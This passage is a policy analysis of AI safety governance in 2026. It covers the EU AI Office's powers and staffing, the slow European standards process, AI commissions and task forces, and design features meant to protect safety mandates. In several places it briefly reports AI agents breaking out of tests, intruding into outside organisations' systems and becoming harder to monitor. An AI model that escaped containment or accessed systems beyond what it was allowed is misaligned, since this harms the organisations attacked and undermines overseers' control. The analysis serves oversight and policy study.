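The AI Office's staff is small for its job. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* estimate of about 40 people in the safety unit. The whole office had more than 125 staff in 2025, so roughly a third may work on safety, though the two figures come from different years. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit is less than half the size of AISI's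 technical staff in 2025, although the AI Office, unlike AISI, can compel companies to cooperate.

There are also signs that safety competes with other topics for the AI Board's attention. When the Board met on 18 November 2026, the opening remarks covered AI innovation month and a summit on AI adoption. Members then heard about industrial AI, help for small companies and trials of self-driving vehicles, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They also discussed recent advances in AI and how countries were enforcing the Act's bans. Safety was thus one topic among many for the body that had to approve the code, as one would expect from Ocasio's account of attention.

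According to the *New York Times* report, fears about Europe's competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by September whether to regulate more strongly. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted. The commissioners decide how hard to press American companies, so more staff in the safety unit would not settle that question.

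### Using the new powers

Companies' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue them after August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, recalls in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision in that first year was very cooperative.

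The powers themselves are considerable, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and the Commission's own list make clear.

| Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand information and documents | Several rounds since August |
| Get access to a model and evaluate it | None |
| Require a company to reduce a risk | None |
| Fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
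| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office, a unit of 40, also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

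The harder test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the office's questions to developers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape from. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

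By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's sources. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the decision could slip to January and that the Commission would confirm only having sent questions and assessing the replies.

The main obstacle is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat them as failures to assess risk properly, but lawyers have questioned whether the law extends that far. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ran into a similar difficulty. Legislators wrote the testing exemption in 2024, before the code existed, so neither the code's drafters nor the AI Office can be blamed for it.

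Three research groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, raised the concern in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to check these claims, including how much computing power a company uses, and to follow up its questions with evaluations and fines where necessary.

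The handoff put the code under a body with much more authority. The chairs could only propose commitments, whereas the AI Office can investigate companies that fall short of the Act. The Office's influence is much less certain. Its four months of requests could mean that it is carefully building a case, or that it will hesitate when it has to impose a fine. A model evaluation or a binding order would help show which is true.

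### Asking a committee for standards

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are also quite general. For instance, a provider must manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. The EU relies on harmonised standards to turn these requirements into instructions an engineer can follow. A company that follows a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement unless there is evidence that it hasn't.

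The route to such a standard has several stages:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies.
2. Experts in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, write a draft in working groups and try to reach consensus.
3. In a public enquiry, the national bodies collect comments at home and vote on the draft.
4. The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on the revised text. Larger countries count for more.
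5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity takes effect.

Consensus here means that no important group still firmly opposes the draft on a substantial point after the committee has tried to reconcile views, so it doesn't require unanimity. A determined minority can take up much of the committee's time, though it can't veto a standard outright.

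No single participant controls the text for long. An engineer from an AI company may draft a clause, but the national bodies vote on it. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to the standard, as its *General FAQ* implies, but it can't rewrite the standard as it likes.

JTC 21 dates from 2021 and is large. More than 300 experts from 24 countries met in Stavanger in May 2025, and over 1,000 more belonged to the national committees that contribute to JTC 21's work, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025).

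### The missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date. In June 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026. Before the second deadline was official, the two bodies were already saying that the standards would not be ready until 2026, and a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives.

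Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group concerned with AI standards, blames the subject's complexity, a shortage of resources, the need to consult so many people and the novelty of some of the Act's requirements. Existing international standards did not cover everything the Act requires. Elsewhere, Smith describes heated disputes within the committee over its working methods and who could take part.

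In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21, a standing committee, to set up a small drafting group very like a task force, because their ordinary procedure was too slow. The group would bring together experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC also agreed to skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

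The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. Its public enquiry was about to begin in October 2025. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the standard's reference was in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. The other standards were still in development that month, so the end-of-year target looked hard to meet.

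By then, an amending regulation of May 2026, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, had moved the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's note, the missing standards were one reason for the postponements.

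By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and it points companies to the code instead. The code was meant to be used until standards arrived, which now looks likely to take years. However, following the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

### A group that may draft but not decide

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, separates drafting from approval more clearly. It can set up a temporary "focus group" to explore a new subject quickly, and people can join without belonging to an ITU member organisation. A focus group can write documents but can't approve a standard. Only a permanent study group can start the approval process, during which ITU members can object.

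In July 2018, one of these permanent bodies, Study Group 16, approved ITU's *Terms of Reference* (2018) for a focus group on AI for health. Some AI systems could already match doctors at tasks such as recognising skin diseases. The focus group worked on how to judge whether such systems were good enough to use. It met 19 times over five years and covered ethics, regulation, technology and clinical evaluation.

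When ITU's focus group on AI for health closed, it sent 36 finished documents to Study Group 16 (now Study Group 21), according to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*. The World Health Organization, a partner in the work, published some of them as its own guidance. In July 2023, ITU launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, with the World Health Organization and the UN's intellectual property agency.

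The 36 are submissions, and there doesn't seem to be a public tally of how many ITU has since approved as standards, so a success rate can't be calculated. In June 2025, about two years after the focus group finished, Britain sent the study group a paper entitled "ITU Focus Group AI4H deliverables" (ITU, 2025). This suggests that members were still discussing what to do with the documents, but the paper is open only to people with an ITU account.

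A low adoption rate would not by itself prove that the permanent group had neglected health. Some of the 36 documents give ethical or regulatory advice that would not suit a technical standard, and doctors can use the World Health Organization's versions without waiting for ITU. A better test would compare each document that the focus group intended as a standard with whatever ITU finally approved.

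| | EU code of practice | European AI standards | ITU health documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | 13 independent experts | Experts in JTC 21 | A temporary focus group |
| Who can change it later | The AI Office can organise a revision | JTC 21, after comments from national bodies | The permanent study group |
| Who must agree | The AI Office and the AI Board; each company signs for itself | National standards bodies, then the Commission for legal effect | ITU's members |
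| Who enforces it | The AI Office enforces the Act's duties behind it | Mostly national authorities, through the Act | Nobody, unless a country makes it compulsory |
| Time taken | Under ten months | Over three years for the first | Five years to draft, with approval to follow |

### When a delay also weakens the rules

A standard that arrives two years late may still include everything the Commission asked for. To show that the committee had weakened it, one would have to find a requirement that was reduced or dropped between the request and the published text, and there is no such evidence for EN 18286. The Commission's final check gives some protection against weakening, since a standard that clearly fell short of the Act should not be referenced in the Official Journal, but the process has no comparable protection against delay.

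The multitask model doesn't explain the delay very well either. CEN and CENELEC write standards for everything from toys to lifts, but their committee JTC 21 works only on AI, so its members were not neglecting AI for work that was better rewarded. They had a very large task and had to agree with one another about it.

Delay can still cause some of the same harm as weaker rules. The Act's duties for high-risk systems generally do not cover a system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its provider later changes the design significantly. Postponing the duties by 16 months therefore gives companies that much longer to launch systems that may never have to meet them. A hiring tool launched in early 2027, for example, could stay in use for years without having to comply.

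The delay also reopened the law, because once legislators had to change the dates, everyone who disliked the Act could ask for other changes. The reopening tightened the rules as well as loosening them. The same package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

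Attempts to make up time also have drawbacks. Under the October 2025 measures, if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, JTC 21 saves the comments from the enquiry for the standard's next version. A known fault could therefore remain in a text that companies already use to show they comply with the law. A small drafting group also leaves more of the early choices to the few people with the time and money to take part. CEN and CENELEC reply that the wider working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, which remains open to everyone. This is a fair answer if people can still change the draft at that stage.

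### What consensus is good for

The best argument for the slow procedure is legitimacy. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. If a few unelected experts could write them alone, they would in effect decide what the law requires of thousands of companies. A national vote gives those affected at least an indirect say.

However, this depends on who takes part. A dispute about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21 led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, according to an Ombudsman document. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the process more transparent. A large company can pay staff to attend years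 of meetings, but a charity for disabled jobseekers probably can't. If outsiders also can't see who argued for what, agreement among the participants is a weaker guarantee that the rules are fair.

Consensus also helps standards spread. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, all their members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. EN 18286 therefore reaches 34 countries without a separate campaign in each. The code had no such mechanism, and Meta could decline to sign it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can publish guidance without asking national delegations, but companies are free to ignore it.

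A long enquiry also helps catch mistakes, because it gives the people who will have to use a standard time to point out where it makes no sense in a hospital or a small firm. This is an advantage for high-risk systems, which cover more industries than any small group could know well. The argument is weaker for frontier AI, because the models can change more than the draft does in three years.

The code gained some of the same benefit much faster by drawing comments from over 1,000 people without needing them to agree. That left 13 people to decide which objections deserved an answer, and no permanent committee to keep the code up to date. The code was finished a year before AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other organisations, and the AI Office will have to start any revision to deal with that.

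## Recommendations: who acts on them when an AI commission closes

When a commission closes with a report, the officials who receive its recommendations have no duty to accept them and can usually ignore them without replying. A draft standard, by contrast, goes to a committee that must vote on it.

### What a recommendation needs

Suppose a commission recommends that "the government should test powerful AI models before release". A year later, nobody could say who had failed to do it. The commission could instead ask Congress to make the commerce secretary test every model above a stated threshold from 1 January, with $50 million a year for the work and an annual check by federal auditors. That version has four things the first one lacks:

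- an owner, who will have to explain any failure;
- a vehicle, meaning a bill, executive order or budget that turns the advice into an instruction;
- a date, after which everyone can see that the work is late;
- someone other than the owner who checks the work.

A commission can specify what is needed to carry out its recommendations, but only politicians can provide it. In the United States, the hardest part is often finding a bill to include them in, because Congress passes few major laws. It does pass a defence bill nearly every year, so commissions try to get their proposals into that. The defence bill that became law in January 2021 enacted 25 recommendations from a commission on cybersecurity, according to Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. Four of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress, who could work on the bill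 themselves.

After that commission closed, some of those involved kept publishing a yearly scorecard of its recommendations. In 2025 they found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully carried out no longer met that standard. A tally made soon after a commission closes can therefore overstate its lasting effect, and few people would have noticed the reversal without the scorecard.

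### Which commissions lead to reform

The political scientist Jordan Tama has done the most systematic work on this question. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), he gathered data on all 51 American commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He measured each commission's effect on policy in two ways and tested statistically which features went with a larger effect. He expected commissions to have more effect if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress had set them up, and if they had a narrow mandate. The main competing hypothesis was that expertise mattered most. For the book that contains this analysis, *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, he also conducted case studies and more than 200 interviews.

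In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, an essay from the same year, he reports that a surprisingly large number of the commissions prompted or influenced important reforms. Those created by presidents generally had more influence than those created by Congress, partly because Congress takes so long to set one up and choose its members that the chance for reform may pass. More than two-thirds issued unanimous final reports, which helped, but unanimity was rarely enough to bring about reform without a crisis.

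*Crises, Commissions, and Reform* argues that politicians feel pressure to act after a disaster but can't agree on what to do. A respected bipartisan group gives them a proposal to unite around, which the paper calls a "focal point".

One of his examples shows how long this can take. In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned of a direct attack on American soil within 25 years. The new administration largely ignored the warning. After the attacks of 11 September, when the commission had already finished its work, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the two men to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. The government created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002.

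Duck of Minerva's *Too Soon for a Coronavirus Commission* points out that others have reached gloomier conclusions. The political scientist Amy Zegart examined twelve major studies, published between 1991 and 2001, that made 340 recommendations for American intelligence agencies. Before the September 2001 attacks, the government had successfully carried out only 35 of them and had taken no action on 268. Zegart and Tama disagree less than these figures suggest, because she counted individual recommendations and stopped at the crisis, while he looked for important reforms and included what happened afterwards.

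Some of the reforms would probably have happened without a commission, though, because presidents appoint commissions after disasters, when politicians already want change. The case for crediting the commission is stronger than most for the Department of Homeland Security, because a congressional aide said the department would not exist without it.

His findings may also be too optimistic a guide to AI commissions. He notes that national security reforms are easier to pass because they rarely affect most Americans' daily lives directly. He contrasts them with the tax and spending proposals of a 2010 commission on the federal debt, which were bound to meet strong opposition. Rules for AI companies fall somewhere in between, because most voters would hardly notice a testing requirement but a few very rich companies would.

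### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission in 2018, largely out of concern about competition with China. Its members, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published a final report of more than 750 pages on 1 March 2021. By then they had been sending Congress recommendations for over a year, and some had already become law through the same defence bill as the cybersecurity proposals. They also supplied draft wording for bills, which saved legislators some drafting.

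Many of the recommendations have several parts, so any total depends on how one divides them. Nine prominent ones give a rough picture.

| Proposal | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep decisions to use nuclear weapons in human hands | The US government stated this as policy in 2022, and China's president agreed to the principle in 2024 | Adopted |
| Have NIST provide standards, measures and tools for judging AI systems | NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023 | Adopted |
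| Give each national security agency a senior official for responsible AI | Agencies across the government appointed chief AI officers, whose job includes promoting AI | Altered |
| Build shared computing resources for researchers | A pilot scheme opened in January 2024 | Altered |
| Give chip factories a 40% tax credit | Congress approved 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in 2025 | Altered |
| Create a National Technology Foundation | The National Science Foundation gained a new technology directorate | Altered |
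| Raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Spending stayed far below this | Dropped |
| Set up a White House technology council led by the vice president | No such council followed | Dropped |
| Open a national academy to train digital civil servants | Congress did not create one | Dropped |

Of the nine proposals, two were adopted more or less as written, four were altered and three were dropped. A different choice of nine would give a different tally, and counting each proposal equally hides how much they differ in size. The chip subsidies were worth tens of billions of dollars, while a statement about nuclear weapons cost nothing. The subsidies also had many other supporters during a worldwide chip shortage, so the commission was not solely responsible for them.

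The main safety proposals did better than the spending ones, probably because they required so little of anyone powerful. Companies are free to ignore the NIST framework, and few people in Washington wanted a computer to decide on a nuclear strike. The fate of the responsible AI officials is more worrying. The commissioners wanted a senior person in each security agency to concentrate on whether AI systems could be trusted. The chief AI officers must do that and also get their agencies to use more AI. The multitask model predicts that this combination will favour visible adoption over safety.

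The commission did somewhat better than Tama's findings would predict. It had a very broad subject and Congress created it without a disaster to prompt it, so it should have achieved little. The regular defence bill helped, and fear of China may have had some of the same effect as a crisis, although it pushed legislators towards chips and research more than towards safety.

### The UN advisory body

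In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed 39 experts to advise on the international governance of AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations in September 2024.

| Recommendation | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An independent scientific panel | The General Assembly established one in August 2025 | Adopted |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | The Assembly agreed to a yearly dialogue, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 | Altered |
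| An exchange on AI standards | Existing standards organisations started a shared database and held meetings | Altered |
| A network to build up countries' AI skills | Governments made general promises of partnership | Altered |
| A global fund for AI | Guterres set out ways to pay for one, but governments had not created it by the end of 2025 | Not carried out |
| A framework for AI training data | A UN working group took up data governance in general | Altered |
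| A small AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for all digital technologies opened in January 2025 | Altered |

Governments promised the panel and the dialogue unusually early. They did so in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that they adopted three days after the experts published their report. Diplomats had been able to read the experts' interim report since the previous December. Much of the experts' influence therefore came before they finished, as it did for the American commission. A temporary body that shares its views only when it closes may well miss the negotiations.

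The data framework and the AI office went to bodies with broader remits, much as happens when an existing body absorbs a task force. Those bodies could give AI less attention, but no office had held the narrower job before, so there is no earlier effort to compare with theirs.

The scientific panel is the most important safety proposal to survive. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly assessment of what AI can do and what risks it poses. The Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses and told it not to prescribe policies. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the list of members and two, including the United States, voted against it. The panel can therefore publish without American approval, but the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, has shown little interest in acting on its findings.

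Nobody in this arrangement can inspect a company or require a test. The experts considered recommending an international agency with the authority to verify and enforce rules, but decided it was too early. Because the experts left this power out, rather than governments removing it after the expert body closed, anyone who compares only the seven recommendations with the results would miss it.

### California's working group

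In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a group on how California should regulate frontier AI. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. On 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

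The group offered principles and avoided endorsing any particular bill, but six of its ideas are specific enough to trace:

- Publication of safety practices was adopted. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model.
- Incident reporting was adopted. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
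- Protection for whistleblowers was adopted, mainly for employees who work on the most serious safety risks.
- A threshold based on more than computing power was adopted. The strictest duties apply to developers that use a very large amount of computing power to train a model and also have annual revenue above $500 million.
- Assessment by outsiders was altered. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.
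- Legal protection for independent researchers who test models without a company's permission was dropped.

Four recommendations were adopted, one was altered and one was dropped, which is clearly the best result of the three. The altered and dropped recommendations both concern outside scrutiny. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes. Californians can now read what a company says about its own safety, but with less assurance that anyone independent has checked it.

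California's recommendations had what they needed to be acted on: a committed sponsor in State Senator Scott Wiener, a bill already moving through the legislature, and a deadline when the session ended in September. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the resulting law. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. AI safety might be neglected in an office with such broad duties, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year, which will give outsiders some way to notice.

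California also fits the pattern in which executive commissions have more influence, since the governor who asked for the advice later signed the law. This makes it harder to tell how much difference the group made. Newsom had already rejected a stricter bill, and he chose the people who advised him on a replacement. They may have persuaded him, or given him a respectable reason to sign what he would have accepted anyway. Either way, their ideas became law, and a future governor can't remove them without the legislature.

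### A report that keeps being repeated

The International AI Safety Report avoids part of this problem because it makes no policy recommendations. Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 commissioned it to summarise the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and its advisory panel has members from some 30 countries and several international organisations. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit.

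A commission needs somebody else to follow up its recommendations, but experts who report every year can do some of this themselves. If ministers ignore a warning one year, the experts can return to it with new evidence the next. The report can also influence officials who never promised to follow it. Kyle, for example, cited it when he explained why AISI would keep studying loss of control.

The report's future is much less certain than its record suggests. AISI hosts the secretariat that organises the writing, and the British government pays for it. No treaty or British statute guarantees another edition, so a British minister who wanted to save money could end the report by not funding the next one. The summits that give it a deadline also depend on a new country volunteering to host. The United States backed the 2025 report but not the 2026 one, which was still published but carried less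 weight.

The UN panel now has a task similar to the older report's and a firmer mandate, since the General Assembly would have to vote to abolish it. Governments might reasonably ask why they need both. The older report has a tested method, close ties to people who evaluate models and a narrower subject. The panel answers to nearly every country, including many that had no say at Bletchley. If Britain let the report lapse because the panel existed, that would be a handoff to a broader body, and one could compare how many pages the report and the panel's work each gave to loss of control and weapons.

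### The Super Intelligence Force

The next test is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, a few days after the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), the force must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government is responsible for.

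Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group somewhat resembles the White House council that the National Security Commission on AI proposed in 2021, though the vice president does not lead it and there is no sign that anyone had that proposal in mind.

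Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began on 15 October, when the members adopted their charter at their first official meeting. That puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would put it at 1 February.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the recommendations will go to the president. News reports of the charter don't name a permanent agency that will carry them out. Kupor suggested that AI regulation might end up divided among several agencies, but said it was too early to know. Dividing it could assign each risk to people who understand it, but it could also leave nobody responsible for risks that don't belong to a particular industry, such as loss of control.

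At the first meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third is the closest to what AISI calls loss of control, and its inclusion is encouraging. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems, and Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the accord.

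The task force has already obtained some commitments with deadlines. In December it met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). Each agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and that by 31 January it would have minimum standards for its internal controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

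These promises specify who will act and by when, which the September accord did not. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it little access and still keep its promise.

Curi reports that Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law. A company that misleads investors about an audit can face lawsuits and penalties, so a voluntary promise may gain some legal force once the company describes it to investors. This is a reasonable point, but securities law, which protects investors against false statements, does not protect the public against a danger that a company discloses accurately and does nothing about.

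A private body might take over the work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organisation, which would set safety standards for its own members. As chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw one such organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves. He would add members from banking, health care and public-interest groups, and bring in a national laboratory to help decide what to measure.

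The comparison with stockbrokers leaves out their regulator's legal backing. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join it, and the government must approve most of its rules. An AI organisation without similar backing could lose any member that disliked a standard. Nguyen does expect the task force to consider whether the government needs further powers over such a body, and how seriously to take the rest of the proposal would depend largely on its answer.

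The task force has some of the advantages that Tama found in successful commissions, since a president created it and it began work after a summer of serious AI incidents. It lacks the independence and bipartisan membership that he thinks make commissions credible, so it may have more trouble persuading Congress. But its members run agencies and could carry out some of their own recommendations immediately. They also disagree about oversight. Curi describes Bessent and Wiles as favouring some, while Michael is wary of anything that slows development. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports that Clayton said the group will also prevent overregulation, and his statement gives members who want less oversight a strong argument.

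When the report arrives, the first thing to check is whether each recommendation names an agency or official responsible for it. The second is whether the work has funding. The president's budget proposal is legally due on 1 February, before the report, although presidents often send it late. If it includes no money for this work, new funds will probably have to wait for Congress. It will also matter whether model control is still included alongside cybersecurity and biosecurity, and whether CAISI gets any of the new duties.

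The reporting system for companies may be the best early sign of whether anyone will act on the recommendations, because it has to keep working after the 120 days end. Somebody must read a warning that arrives in March 2027 and be able to make the company fix the problem.

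## Which design features protect a safety mandate

The founders of a safety body can make neglect of its mandate slower, harder or more visible, but they can't make their successors care about it. Six features are supposed to protect the mandate: a specific duty in law, a ring-fenced budget, separation from bodies that promote AI, a leader who is hard to dismiss, a duty to publish and answer findings, and agreed terms for any transfer. Officials have found ways round all six, so the value of each depends largely on how much trouble it causes those who try.

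### A specific duty in law

If a body has a statutory basis, a minister or president needs the legislature's agreement to abolish it or excuse it from its task. This mainly protects the body's authority. If the statute also names the dangers that staff must examine, it protects the range of risks covered.

Lewis, whose work on agency deaths showed how dangerous a change of party can be, also found that agencies insulated from the president tended to last longer. His book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) covers American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Some were insulated by features such as a place outside the cabinet departments, a governing board or fixed terms for their leaders. Congress was more likely to insist on these features when it distrusted the president who would run the agency. In a 2002 article, Lewis and William Howell found that agencies created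 by executive action were significantly less insulated than those created by law. A commerce secretary set up CAISI without a law, so it belongs to the less insulated group.

Insulated agencies are clearly more likely to survive, but legislators may insulate the agencies they care about most and then defend them too, so the design may explain only part of their survival. An agency can also survive with hardly any staff, as the White House pandemic office did.

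A vague duty is easy to satisfy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put CAISI into law and have it evaluate risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The bill does not list loss of control. The director could still study it, because the bill permits any action needed to measure AI risks, but would not have to. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was better on this point because it counted a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or the damage could exceed $1 billion.

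Both bills also contain a sunset clause, which takes effect after five years in the first and three in the second. Legislators who want to close the center could then do so by not renewing it. The five-year clause would take effect at about the age when Carpenter and Lewis found agencies most at risk. But a sunset clause does not always lead to an early end, as the New Deal bodies showed.

### Money that can't go elsewhere

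A ring-fenced budget is meant to protect both the share of effort that goes to safety and the absolute amount of resources it receives. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge failed partly because nobody had to report each quarter how many chips the safety researchers had received.

England introduced a firmer version in 2013, when the government moved local public health teams from the National Health Service to councils, which also run services such as libraries and road repairs, and ring-fenced the money for public health. The following year, the medical journal *BMJ* found that councils were using some of the money to support other services. The Health Foundation calculates that the grant also fell by more than a quarter per person, after inflation, between 2015–16 and 2024–25. The ring-fence limited how councils could spend the grant but did not stop ministers from cutting it.

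The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had stronger protection. Congress created it in 2010 and let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, so that legislators could not cut its funding through the yearly budget. But such protection is of limited use if the person entitled to request the money wants the organisation to do less. In January 2018 the bureau's acting head, Mick Mulvaney, requested nothing for the next quarter because he said it had enough in reserve. In February 2025 another acting head, Russell Vought, also declined new money and told staff to stop most of their work. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

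CAISI's proposed protection is much weaker. The AI Security and Innovation Act authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress must still appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer adds that a House rule limited such bills to $20 million. The bill also lets the center hire only 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, so extra money might not be enough to hire the people it needs.

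The Great American AI Act draft had a more promising funding arrangement. It would have given the center $100 million a year for three years and let it charge fees to auditors and large developers. The fees would have gone into a separate account that the director could spend without waiting for Congress. Testing could then have continued through a bad budget year, though the companies paying the fees would have had a new reason to object to the number of tests.

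Funding also determines how effective legal powers are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that compulsory assessment before release would work only as well as CAISI's staff and tools allow. If the center has too few testers, it must either delay every model or approve some without testing them properly, and companies will press it to approve them.

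The main drawback of ring-fencing is that money reserved for one kind of test can't be redirected when the risks change. Ring-fencing money for safety work as a whole avoids most of this problem but makes relabelling easier, since a manager can call almost any work on a model's reliability "safety".

### Separation from promotion

Separation means that safety staff report to different managers, and preferably a different minister, than the people whose success depends on spreading AI. This should protect the share of effort that goes to safety, as the multitask model suggests, and make it easier to publish bad news.

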